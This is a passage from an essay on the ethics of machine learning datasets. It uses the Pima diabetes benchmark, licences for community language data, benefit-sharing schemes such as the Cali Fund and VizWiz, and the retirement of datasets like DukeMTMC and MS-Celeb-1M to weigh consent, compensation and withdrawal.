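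The income forecast also looks optimistic. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand their dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly fees start at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grow by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months, those fees would total about 16% of the original cost, enough to pay for less than two more hours of speech at the original price. The Nwulite Obodo licence has even less of a track record. By April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one dataset that used it.

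### Can a licence do the work of consent?

A licence sets terms between the holder of the data and the people who want to use them. Consent comes earlier, between the speaker and whoever makes the recording. Even a well-written licence would not make a secret recording acceptable, and choosing a licence does not show that anyone explained it to the speakers. Tarkowski quotes Okorie's observation, from a workshop, that many people working on language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. They could hardly have explained the terms to the people they recorded.

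Even when the speakers understood and agreed to the terms, and the licence records those terms accurately, it can still fail to protect their data because a contract binds only those who accept it. A company that asks Te Hiku for access has to accept the station's conditions, but a company that uses a program to collect audio from thousands of websites may never agree to any. To act against that company, the station needs a right it can enforce without a contract, which usually means copyright.

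Communities often don't hold the copyright in their language data. The rights in an old recording may belong to the broadcaster, university or missionary society that made it, and nobody owns a language's vocabulary. UBC Indigenous Initiatives note that collective ownership fits poorly with copyright law in general. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, suggests that African dataset creators may have copyright or property rights through ownership, possession or custody. But the creator may be a university or company, so these rights protect speakers only if the creator acts for them. Even a clear copyright may not be enough, because AI companies have argued that training on protected work is fair use, as Stability AI did when artists sued it in 2023.

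Conditions also get lost when people copy data. One user uploaded the Pima dataset with a label that waived all rights to it, despite having no authority over the original records. Somebody could do the same with a folder of Dholuo recordings, and the next person to download it would have no reason to suspect that its use had ever been restricted.

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which works on a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids unauthorised data mining. A dictionary is hard to protect because learners need to look up words, and a program can copy the whole dictionary while appearing to do the same. Azin and colleagues report that the project once demanded the deletion of data that someone had improperly extracted and put in AI repositories, but they do not report whether the repositories complied. The policy had not prevented the copying, but it gave the project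 clear grounds for its demand. The Akimel O'odham lacked such grounds when their records appeared online with no conditions attached.

A licence can't replace consent, but it can show later users what the speakers consented to, and many researchers will respect a limit if they know about it. Contributors can't rely on everyone doing so, and if some use of the data would seriously harm them, it is safer not to publish it.

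### Do restrictions leave small languages worse served?

Critics of the Nwulite Obodo licence included advocates of open data, who worried that it would restrict access to a shared resource. They have a good practical argument, because withholding even a few hours of recordings can make a visible difference to speech recognition when a language has little public data. Rajab and colleagues found only about 61 hours of public speech data for isiXhosa, a language with millions of native speakers. When they trained an existing model from Meta on less than eight hours of their new recordings, its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the true improvement could be somewhat larger or smaller.

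Conditions also deter people from using the data. A doctoral student in Toronto who has to negotiate a benefit before using Dholuo recordings may decide to work on Spanish instead. Companies may use whatever data they can find, much of which will be bad. If Te Hiku does not share its recordings of elders and FLEURS stays public, developers elsewhere will test their Māori models on the speech of four readers, two of whom mispronounce the language.

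Supporters of the new licences reply that open data mostly helps whoever is already ahead. Tarkowski argues that large companies can combine an open African dataset with their other resources and launch a product before local developers have had time to use the data, leaving those developers struggling to find customers. This is a serious concern for African companies, but it doesn't quite answer the critics, who were asking whether speakers would get good software. Someone who wants to dictate messages in Dholuo may not mind whether the program comes from Nairobi or California, though it might matter more in ten years if the Californian company decides Dholuo is no longer worth supporting.

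People who can't set conditions on how their data is used may not share it at all. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team didn't release them because it couldn't find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. A restrictive licence would have made the sentences available to at least some researchers. Similarly, 2,500 people read phrases for Te Hiku, a station that promised to use the recordings for Māori. Some would probably have read them for an open dataset too, but nobody knows how many.

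Whether restrictions help a community also depends on what it can do with the data it keeps. Te Hiku had an archive, government funding and thousands of volunteers, and it built a model that its listeners can use. The speakers of Kalamang could not realistically do that alone. If they want software in their language, they will need help from an outside laboratory, and a licence that excludes every laboratory would leave them with control of their recordings but no software. They would do better with a licence that lets a laboratory use the recordings on condition that it builds something they have asked for.

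## Benefit-sharing: what is owed, to whom and by whom

Benefit-sharing means giving those who supplied a resource a fair part of what its use yields, in money or another form. A laboratory that used recordings of Kalamang would be practising it if it built the language's speakers a translator in return. The women in the Pima dataset supplied 768 records that thousands of people have since used, and the Akimel O'odham seem to have received nothing for that use. Whether anyone owes them something depends on what the users gained and why such a gain would create a debt.

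### Benefit-sharing, wages, charity and credit

Suppose a company tests blood from people in a village and uses the results to develop a profitable heart drug. Benefit-sharing would be something like 1% of the drug's profits, which the villagers could claim because the drug came partly from them. Other things the villagers might receive are not benefit-sharing. If the company paid each of them $30 for an hour at the clinic, that was a wage, and they would have kept it even if the drug had failed. If a nurse injured someone's arm and the company paid the hospital bill, that was compensation for harm. A line of thanks in a journal article is credit. If the company gives the village school computers because a director liked the place, that is charity, and the company can stop whenever it wants.

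The line between wages and benefit-sharing is disputed. Radin draws on the theorists Melinda Cooper and Catherine Waldby, who call participation in medical research "clinical labor". They argue that ethicists have helped keep compensation inadequate by insisting that participants are volunteers. That is a good argument for paying people properly to be examined. But a wage would cover only the few hours of an examination, and other people have been using these results for more than 35 years.

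Credit can be valuable to a researcher. By the first decade of this century, the UCI repository had more than 1,000 citations, which put it among the 100 most cited "papers" in computer science. David Aha, who started it, told Radin that persuading people to donate datasets had raised his profile in the field. The Akimel O'odham had their name put in the title of a file about a disease, and more credit of that kind would hardly benefit them.

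A fair share of the benefits is also a separate matter from consent. A driver stranded in a snowstorm may agree to pay $900 for a tow that normally costs $150. The bargain is unfair even though the driver consented and is better off for it. People can also benefit from something they never consented to. Henrietta Lacks's children, like nearly everyone, presumably benefited from the polio vaccine, which scientists developed with the help of cells that doctors had taken from their mother without asking her.

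### What people at Gila River received

In the 1990s, when compensation had become an issue, the study began giving residents who came for examinations $50, free transport and a meal at each visit, on top of medical care. Someone who came every two years would have received about $250 in cash over the decade.

The care is harder to value. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, became responsible for the comprehensive care of eligible residents when a hospital opened in 1953, so some of the care people received for taking part may have been care the government already had a duty to provide. But regular glucose tests can find diabetes years before a patient notices symptoms, and for somebody with undiagnosed diabetes they were worth far more than $50.

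Residents mostly did not get help to avoid diabetes. Yong (2015) reports in *Making Indigenous Peoples Equal Partners in Gene Research* that the NIH had promised to develop services that would improve the community's health, but studies of prevention began only in the 1990s, about three decades into the research. The health programmes were small and ran through the existing Indian Health Service. Radin dates the first large prevention programme with Akimel O'odham participants to 1996 and says the NIH took up prevention after critics complained that observation alone had brought no direct benefit to the people observed. Around 2000, rates of diabetes and obesity in the community had still not visibly fallen.

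The NIH could answer that in 1965 nobody knew whether diabetes was preventable, and that researchers had to learn who was at risk before they could test a remedy. This is a fair defence of the first ten or fifteen years, but a weaker one for the 1980s. Doctors in the Chinese city of Da Qing started a trial of diet and exercise in 1986, ten years before the programme at Gila River, without records comparable to the NIH's.

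In its 1996 pamphlet, *The Pima Indians: Pathfinders for Health*, the NIH wrote that the Pima were "giving a great gift to the world" and that "we are all in their debt". Radin mentions a suspicion that the pamphlet was meant to soothe people who felt the NIH had used them as guinea pigs. William Knowler, who had worked on the study since 1975, told a US Senate committee in 2007 that "we are indebted to this community". Such phrases are often just a way of saying thank you and should not be read as a contract, but a debt, unlike a gift, has to be repaid.

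### Gains from the research and gains from the benchmark

According to Yong, the diabetes research was instrumental in showing that type 2 diabetes is partly inherited and connected with obesity. Doctors everywhere use this knowledge, including those who treat patients at Gila River, where more than half of adults have the disease. The Akimel O'odham therefore benefit from the results as patients, perhaps more than most people do. The complaint is that they carried much more of the burden and that the benefits reached them late.

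The benchmark has helped researchers publish papers, teachers run classes, and an electricity project tune its software. There seems to be no public record of any payment, scholarship or clinical tool that reached Gila River because of it. ADAP, the 1988 neural network, came closest to being useful there because it forecast diabetes in women from that community, but no published account describes a Gila River clinic using it.

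A method first tried on these records might, after many changes, now be used in a device that helps a patient in Arizona. But nobody could trace such an indirect benefit, and the inventor could just as well have tried the method on another small dataset.

The care and the $50 can't count as payment for the benchmark either. People received them for attending an examination, and neither side was thinking of a public file that anyone could copy.

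### Exploitation

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one person can take unfair advantage of another even in a deal that both accept and both gain from, like the tow in the snowstorm. A case against the diabetes study along these lines would go as follows:

1. It is wrong to use people's lack of alternatives to get terms that they would otherwise have refused.
2. Many residents of Gila River had few other ways to get good medical care.
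3. The researchers obtained decades of data on terms that people with better alternatives would have refused.
4. So the researchers wronged the participants and owe them a fairer share.

The claim about what people would have refused is doubtful. Residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, have volunteered for a heart study since 1948, though many had good doctors. People join such studies out of curiosity or public spirit. The long wait for prevention is better evidence of unfairness than the size of the payments, because a community with more power would probably have insisted on prevention sooner.

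There is also a puzzle that Wertheimer took seriously. If the NIH had stayed away from Gila River, residents would have received nothing from it and would have had no complaint, so it seems odd that the NIH could do wrong by giving them something. The puzzle is easier to solve here than in most cases because the NIH is part of the federal government, which was already responsible for much of the residents' health care. It was therefore not a stranger with no duty to help.

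Exploitation is a weak argument about the 768 records. A student in Lisbon who downloads the file has never bargained with anyone at Gila River, and Vincent Sigillito, who donated it to the repository, probably hadn't either. Nobody offered the women any price, fair or unfair, for the publication of their records. At most, later users benefit from terms that others set, like someone who is given a shirt made in a sweatshop. That person may owe the workers something, but the manufacturer owes them much more.

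### Unjust enrichment and the Lacks settlements

The law sometimes makes people hand over a gain even though they broke no contract. Lawyers call this ground unjust enrichment, and the estate of Henrietta Lacks has relied on it in a series of lawsuits. ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells* reports a ruling on Ultragenyx, a company that uses the cells to develop gene therapies. In Maryland law, the reasoning has this form:

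1. One party conferred a benefit on another.
2. The recipient knew of the benefit.
3. In the circumstances, it would be unjust for the recipient to keep the benefit without paying for it.
4. So the recipient must pay its value.

The judge found that the estate had pleaded all of this adequately and let the case continue. Like the early ruling for the Havasupai, this one did not decide whether the defendant owed anything.

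The estate first sued in October 2021, against the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. According to a news report republished by the University of Maryland, Thermo Fisher twice tried to have the suit dismissed, arguing that the estate had missed Maryland's deadline of three years after learning the facts. The estate's lawyers argued that the company had kept selling products from the cells long after their origin became well known. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023. Witte (2026) reports in *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* that the drug company Novartis settled in early 2026. The estate had demanded all of Novartis's net profits from commercialising the cells. Seeger Weiss, the family's law firm, lists a third settlement, with the drug company Viatris, and describes the case against Ultragenyx as still active.

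All three settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the family received a token sum or a fortune, and other communities can't use the amounts as a guide to what they might ask for. No court has held that the companies had to pay. The companies probably preferred paying something to facing a public trial about cells taken from a dying Black woman, which is a weaker lesson than people sometimes draw from the case.

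The estate has sued companies that made money from the cells, not the scientists behind the more than 74,000 studies that Seeger Weiss says have used them. Johns Hopkins, whose doctors took the cells, says it never sold or profited from them. A claim for unjust enrichment is a claim to the defendant's gain, so it is most useful when that gain is large and visible.

Groups of donors have sued for unjust enrichment. Families of children with Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder, gave tissue and money to a researcher looking for the gene responsible. His hospital in Miami patented the gene and charged for tests. In 2003 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims, including the one about informed consent, but let the unjust enrichment claim proceed, and the two sides then settled. The hospital's fees looked especially unfair because the families had helped to pay for the research.

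A lawsuit over the Pima dataset would have poor prospects. The file has been public since 1990, so the time limit would be a serious obstacle. Many users know it only as "diabetes" and don't know whose records it contains. Above all, users have gained hardly anything they could hand over. A student who gets a program to work on the data, for example, gains knowledge rather than income that could be shared with the community in Arizona.

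Small gains can add up, though. Suppose the study had offered each woman another $50, its rate in the 1990s, for permission to publish her row. Paying all 768 women would have cost $38,400. The two most popular versions of the task on OpenML have about 198,700 runs between them, so that is roughly 19 cents a run. The figure is only an illustration, because the price is hypothetical and most of the runs are automatic. But it shows why a claim against any one user is hopeless, even if users as a group received something worth paying for.

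Calling the data a gift would also matter in court, because a person who keeps a real gift is not unjustly enriched. Nobody would have to pay the women if they had given their data to the world, as the NIH's pamphlet had it, but they gave it for diabetes research. A donation made for one purpose is still a gift, but the donor has grounds for complaint if it is used for another, as when a coat donated to a homeless shelter goes to the manager's nephew.

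### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the ordinary idea that people who receive something good should make a fitting return, as when someone whose neighbour has fed the cat all summer waters the neighbour's plants in winter. Lawrence Becker made it the subject of a book, *Reciprocity* (1986). Nobody has to have acted wrongly for the duty to arise, which makes it promising for a file that passed between well-meaning people. Applied to the benchmark:

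1. People who willingly accept a benefit from others should make a return that fits the benefit and their own means.
2. Machine learning researchers have willingly used the women's records for decades.
3. They have made no return.
4. So they owe one.

The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if someone throws books into your house, you don't have to pay for them, even if you enjoy reading them. A student whose teacher hands out the Pima file is in much the same position, but a researcher who looked for a free dataset and published a paper using this one is not, because the researcher chose the benefit.

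It is also a little strange to speak of researchers returning a favour, because the women gave their results to doctors, and other people passed them on. But it would be perverse if researchers owed the women less because the women had not freely given them the records.

Reciprocity seems to me the wrong tool for calculating an amount and the right one for explaining why anything is due at all.

 It requires neither a villain nor a traceable profit, and the return can take a form other than money.

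Different users would owe different things. A student probably needs only to read about where the records came from. A website that hosts the file could correct its title and description, which takes little effort. The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, which ran the study, owes the most. Besides handing over a usable copy of the old records, it could pay someone to help the Community's health department analyse them. The department might not want this help and should be free to refuse it.

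Benefits should ideally go to the women or their families. Users of the file can't identify them, although the institute may still have records that would. The practical alternative is to benefit the community as a whole, which is also reasonable because the file draws on relatives' diagnoses and links the whole community's name to a disease. The defect of this approach is that a woman who had moved away would get nothing.

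### Reasonable availability and fair benefits

Research ethicists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when sponsors from rich countries were testing drugs on people who could never afford them. In 1993, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, a body that represents medical associations, issued international guidelines that set a standard called reasonable availability. Under this standard, if a trial succeeds, the sponsor should make the product reasonably available to the community that hosted the trial, such as a village that helped test a malaria drug.

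Critics who met in Malawi in 2001 thought this too narrow. Most studies don't produce a drug, and a village might prefer a well or a trained nurse. They proposed a standard of fair benefits, which counts every kind of benefit to participants and their community, during and after the research, and lets the community decide whether the total is fair. The critics also wanted a public record of such agreements, so that a village could see what others had obtained.

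Alex John London and Kevin Zollman objected in 2010 that this leaves poor communities to bargain against each other. If one village asks for a clinic and another will accept a refrigerator, the sponsor will choose the second. A public record helps villages that don't know they are getting a bad deal, but not those that know and have no better option.

The standard of reasonable availability suits the diabetes study quite well. It implies that the NIH should have shared whatever it learned about preventing diabetes with Gila River, early and in full. For the benchmark, the standard is easy to meet and almost useless. The results are mostly papers and free software, and residents of the reservation can already download them, including a program that scores 76% on records from their grandmothers' generation.

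Fair benefits suits a dataset better because it doesn't depend on a product. But it assumes that the two sides talk before the research happens, while the community still has something to withhold. Once the file was public, the Akimel O'odham had nothing to bargain with. Their position is stronger for new studies, because the 2009 research ordinance lets them refuse a permit. London and Zollman's worry also applies less here than in most places, because researchers can't get this community's long medical history from another community.

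### The Cali Fund

The most ambitious attempt to share benefits from public data concerns the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes. Scientists post these sequences in open databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. A company may consult thousands of sequences for one product, so it is usually impossible to work out which country or community deserves the credit, and benchmarks raise the same difficulty.

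In November 2024, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, agreed to stop trying to trace each genetic sequence. Under their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), companies that profit directly or indirectly from such data should pay into a shared fund, the Cali Fund. The indicative rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue for companies that pass at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed sectors include artificial intelligence services related to sequence data. Public universities and operators of public databases are not expected to pay, but the databases should inform their users about the fund.

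For a company with $1 billion in revenue, 0.1% is $1 million. At least half of that, $500,000, should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities have identified for themselves, though the text adds "where appropriate" and makes this subject to national law. If the company's profit was $40 million, 1% of profit would be $400,000, and the company would presumably choose to pay that lower amount.

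A document prepared before the agreement mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025, the fund had received $1,000 from one company, TierraViva AI, and had paid nothing out. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) records $7 in interest and a $10 administrative fee, which left $997.

By October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix, a British company, had paid $5,000, and E-BIOM, from Belgium, had paid $1,085. Two others had pledged $3,571 between them. The large companies that countries designed the fund to collect from have paid nothing. If Prozomix paid at the suggested rate, its revenue was about $5 million or its profit about $500,000, far below the size at which companies are expected to contribute under the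 decision.

Companies hold back mainly because payment is voluntary. The decision invites governments to encourage payment, but an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had passed or was discussing a law to do so. A company that pays when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage. Companies also reasonably want to be sure that a certificate from the fund will protect them from being charged again under national law.

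Drug companies have deeper objections. Their international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation may be right that sequence data contribute little to some medicines, but the decision already exempts companies that don't use the data.

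Countries reviewed the fund at a conference in Armenia in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts there while the fund stood "nearly empty". The conference president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the same rates and would allow early payouts only once the fund holds $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Two or three of the largest drug companies have combined revenue of $150 billion, 0.1% of which would reach that threshold, but nobody can make them pay.

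None of the Cali Fund's money would go to Gila River for the Pima dataset, because the dataset contains no genetic sequences and the treaty doesn't cover human genetic material. The fund is still a useful model. A similar fund for benchmarks could charge large AI companies a small share of revenue, without having to trace which dataset improved which product, and charge students nothing. On the evidence so far, it would need a law requiring companies to pay. Even the licence fees that some African data projects charge have an advantage over the Cali Fund, because a company has to agree to them before it gets the data.

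### VizWiz

Benefits can be shared in ways other than money, and for some benchmarks these may be better. VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people take a photograph, record a question about it, such as what was in a can, and receive an answer from a sighted person. Danna Gurari and colleagues turned these questions into a benchmark in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018). About 11,000 people had asked some 72,000 questions, and around 48,000 came from users who had agreed to share them anonymously. After removing material that might identify someone, the researchers published just over 31,000, each with ten answers from paid workers.

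| | Pima dataset | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Why people supplied the data | Diabetes research and medical care | To get a question answered |
| Permission to publish | No record of any | Users chose whether to share |
| What a program has to do | Forecast diabetes from eight measurements | Answer a blind person's question about a photograph |
| Who gains if programs improve | Mostly the researchers | Blind people, if the programs reach them |

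A third of the VizWiz questions were left out of the shared collection because the people who asked them had not agreed to publication. The choice of task matters even more. A program that improves on VizWiz gets better at answering the kind of questions its blind users asked, whereas raising a score on the Pima dataset from 76% to 77% changes nothing for anyone with diabetes. VizWiz pictures are often blurred or badly framed because the photographers couldn't see them, and a program trained only on sighted people's tidy photographs would have trouble with them. Even developers who use the benchmark only to advertise a general-purpose model therefore have a reason to make it handle such pictures.

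VizWiz is an imperfect model of sharing. Sighted researchers ran the project, and its users had no vote on who could download the data. A company can use the benchmark to improve a product and then charge blind customers more than they can afford. But users had already received answers from the app, so even those who never saw a better program benefited. A community's records can't always be turned into a task that serves the community, and missing insulin readings probably rule this out for the Pima file.

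### Untraceable value, pressure to consent and capture

Many computer scientists would object that nobody can say what a dataset is worth, because a model may learn from ten thousand sources and removing any one of them might change nothing. This is a strong objection to royalties for the Pima dataset, which would make little sense at 19 cents a run. It is a much weaker objection to benefits that don't depend on tracing a model's performance to a particular dataset. The Cali Fund's formula uses a company's size, and VizWiz's users benefit from the task itself. A hospital that plans to publish a benchmark could agree on a benefit with the community beforehand, such as two years of a data analyst's salary, and pay it whether or not the benchmark becomes widely used.

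Payment can also distort consent. A mother who needs $50 for groceries may sign a form she would otherwise have rejected. The danger is greatest when the research could injure her. Publishing her blood pressure without her name involves no physical risk, although it may contribute to stigma, and paying her nothing would leave her just as poor. Medical care probably pressures people more than cash does, because someone who is ill can't easily turn it down. Researchers can reduce the pressure by giving the benefit to the whole community, including those who refuse to take part. They should not make it depend on how many people sign up, because neighbours will then press each other to join.

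The objection about leaders is harder to answer. Money meant for a people may stay with a few officials or well-connected families and never reach the woman whose blood was tested. Control of money is already disputed in biodiversity funding. Chauhan (2026) reports in *More biodiversity funding is reaching Indigenous communities* that nearly 39% of new biodiversity money from the Global Environment Facility, a large international fund, goes to projects led by Indigenous peoples and local communities, but they are still fighting for direct control of such funds. The draft decision from Armenia would let money pass through institutions that communities choose, national governments, or a mixture of the two, though a government ministry can keep the money for itself as easily as a village chief can.

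Public accounts are the most obvious protection against misuse, and confidential settlements like those over Lacks's cells are a bad precedent. Services such as dialysis are also harder to steal than cash. But outsiders should be careful about citing the risk of misuse, because it gives them a convenient reason to keep the money. Universities misspend funds too, and nobody suggests withholding their funding until they stop. For the Pima dataset, the sums are too small to corrupt a government that runs its own health services. At a hypothetical price of $50 a woman, the total might pay for a year or two of college for one student from Gila River.

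## Withdrawing a dataset that everyone already has

A woman whose measurements are in the Pima dataset might want to have her row deleted rather than be paid, and her community's council might want the whole file gone. Both requests would be hard to carry out because people have been copying the file since 1990 and nobody has a list of who has it.

### Withdrawal and retirement

A person withdraws from a dataset when they take back permission to use their own records. A community withdraws when its recognised authority, such as a tribal council, refuses or takes back permission to use data about the group. A dataset is retired when its curator, whoever maintains and distributes it, decides to stop distributing it or stop recommending it, which can happen even if nobody in the dataset has complained.

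People who withdraw before a dataset is public can get nearly everything they want. *HABIT* (2026) describes a collection of robot-training videos showing about ten people at one institution, and sets out what happens if one of them withdraws. Before publication, the developers would delete every video of that person, including backups and anything derived from the videos. After publication, they would remove the person from the copies they control within fourteen business days, leave them out of later releases and stop using their videos. The consent form includes a warning that nobody can recall copies other people have already downloaded.

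A curator can do a little more if they know who has the data. *BabelFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faked videos, plans to share its data only with verified academic researchers who sign an agreement. If a participant withdraws, its curators will remove the person's recordings and every fake that uses their face or voice, then tell everyone with a copy to delete the same material. This depends on the recipients' honesty, and anyone who keeps the old version can compare it with the new one to see exactly who withdrew.

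*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that European law gives people a right to have personal data erased but does not specify how far a deletion must reach. French regulators fined the online retailer Brico Privé €500,000 because it deactivated customers' accounts but kept their data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million because it went too far, passing removal requests on to the websites that had published the material. Neither case involved a benchmark, but a curator deciding whom to tell about a withdrawal faces a similar problem.

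Removing the names from a table makes it almost impossible for one person to withdraw, because nobody can tell which row is theirs. A community can still withdraw from a file that names it. Its council can't recall existing copies, but it can object publicly, so curators would no longer have to guess what the community wants.

### What happened to DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the best evidence on what retiring a dataset achieves. It examines three collections of pictures of people. DukeMTMC is surveillance footage that Duke University researchers recorded on campus, and MS-Celeb-1M is a Microsoft collection of about 10 million web pictures of 100,000 people. The creators of both took them offline in the first half of 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the pictures and how others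 were using them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still in use.

Peng and colleagues first listed each dataset's known derivatives, meaning both modified versions of the data and models already trained on it. They then searched for papers that cited the dataset or a derivative, and read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data, because researchers often cite a dataset without using it.

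| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 |
| Papers that used the data or a derivative | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, after retirement | 73 | 54 |
| Derived datasets still online with original pictures | 2 | 5 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | none found | 20 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the true figures for 2020 were probably around 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M. Some researchers may have run their experiments before the datasets went offline, since papers take months to appear. But in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post about the same project, Peng and colleagues reported that many of the later DukeMTMC papers appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences, where reviewers could have objected.

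Most of the use in 2020 was through derivative datasets. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, contained images of individual pedestrians cropped from the Duke videos to test whether a program could recognise the same person on another camera. It became much more popular than the original. The retirement had some effect, since Peng and colleagues could no longer find the full footage anywhere, but the cropped images were still available.

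The creators also gave little explanation. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and admitted breaking the review board's rules, but not on any official page, and the dataset's website stopped working. The licences, including the one that banned redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M, disappeared with the websites. A student who found a copy in 2020 might not have known that anything was wrong with it.

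The study shows that taking down a web page doesn't stop a field from using data it has come to rely on. It can't show how many uses the retirements prevented, because nobody knows how widely the datasets would otherwise have been used.

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that most of the best-known face datasets are no longer available from their original sources, but that people frequently redistribute them. LAION-5B, an enormous list of links to captioned web images, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers released a version without the links to that material in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). By then, companies had used the original to train commercial image generators, although the developers had advised against deploying systems built on it without careful investigation.

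Even a clear notice may be missing from copies of the data. Scientific journals have formal procedures for retracting papers, and *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested whether retractions reach peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. It estimates that the collection contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of 145, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Notices about withdrawn benchmarks will probably be missing more often, because a retracted paper at least has a journal responsible for it.

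### Removing data from a trained model

The 20 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M are also a problem, because someone can use such a model to recognise faces without having the pictures. Of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues originally found, 18 offered their models under licences that allow commercial use, although the dataset's own licence allowed only non-commercial research. One developer said in an online discussion that everyone assumes data licences don't apply to models because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

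Deleting someone's row from a table doesn't change the other rows, but a trained model has no row to delete. Suppose a program learns from the 768 Pima records one at a time, adjusting its formula slightly after each. Every adjustment starts from the formula the previous one produced, so the 300th woman's record affects all 468 adjustments after hers, and her influence is mixed with everyone else's in the same few numbers. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without her record. That takes seconds with a small table, but training a large model can take months and cost many millions of dollars.

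Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data among, say, ten models and combines their answers by vote. If someone withdraws, only the model trained on their data needs retraining. The developer has to plan for this from the start, and each model may be less accurate because it is trained on only a tenth of the data. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the person's data, but it is difficult to prove that they worked.

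Developers also have to know what to remove. *OriginBlame* (2026) explains that training data comes from thousands of sources, and that processing breaks the link between a line of text and its contributor. The paper introduces software that preserves this link, so a developer can list every line from one author. That would help with withdrawal, but it means keeping a record of who contributed what, which de-identification is supposed to remove.

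Sometimes a model retains specific items from its training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes how researchers gave image generators captions from the generators' training data and got back pictures almost identical to the originals. Deleting the dataset would not remove those pictures from the models.

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, because it had misled those users about how it used the pictures. This remedy requires an identifiable company that has broken the law, so it would be little use against thousands of students who have each trained a small model on a public dataset.

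The problem is smaller for evaluation data. If researchers have only tested a model on a woman's record, the model has learned nothing from it, so when she withdraws they need to recalculate a score but not change the model. Researchers also discard most models they train on small benchmarks. For withdrawals from the Pima dataset, the copied files therefore matter more than the models.

### The argument that the data are already public

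A researcher who knows the history of the Pima dataset might still use it, on these grounds:

1. The records are already public, and one researcher's refusal will not change that.
2. One more use makes no difference to the women or their community.
3. A use that makes no difference to anyone wrongs no one.
4. So one more use wrongs no one.

The first premise is true, but it shows only that people can get the records, not that anyone had the right to release them. It serves mainly to support the second premise.

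The second premise is close to true for a student who runs the file through a program once and forgets about it. But a published paper helps keep the dataset standard. The effect of any one paper is small, but if a few hundred researchers each reason that theirs makes no difference, their papers together will keep the dataset in use and lead more people to adopt it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice. Together, they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible. His point about small contributions also applies to adding a little more stigma to a people's name, though that harm is nothing like torture.

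The defender can reply that the dataset will stay popular whatever this one researcher does. That is probably right, so the reason against any single use is weak. But the reasons in favour are often weak too, since almost any small table would do for a classroom exercise. A researcher who needs the file to check a suspicious medical result has a better reason. Somebody who selects datasets for a benchmark suite can't make the defender's reply, because that choice leads to thousands of further uses. Curators can't avoid the question by leaving the dataset where it is, because, as Ciston writes in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), taking no position on a dataset's ethics is still taking a position.

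The third premise assumes there is no wrong without harm. Suppose a man finds a stranger's diary on a train, reads it, and hands it in to lost property. The owner never finds out and is no worse off, but most people would say he wronged her. If a thief had already posted the diary online, reading it there would still seem wrong, though less so than posting it.

A defender might answer that reading the diary exposes its owner, while eight measurements without a name expose nobody. That answer largely works, and the third premise holds, if people's claim over their records is only about privacy. But if the claim also comes from the terms on which they handed over the information, a use outside those terms can wrong them even when nobody knows who they are. The Havasupai case supports the second view, since the donors' complaint about migration research was not mainly that strangers could identify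 them. Still, most of the wrong is done by whoever released the records without permission, and only a little by someone who downloads them decades later.

Peng and colleagues usefully distinguish blame from responsibility. A lecturer who has used the Pima file for years is not to blame for its release, but could easily replace it, which would spare every future class the same question.

### The loss of comparable results

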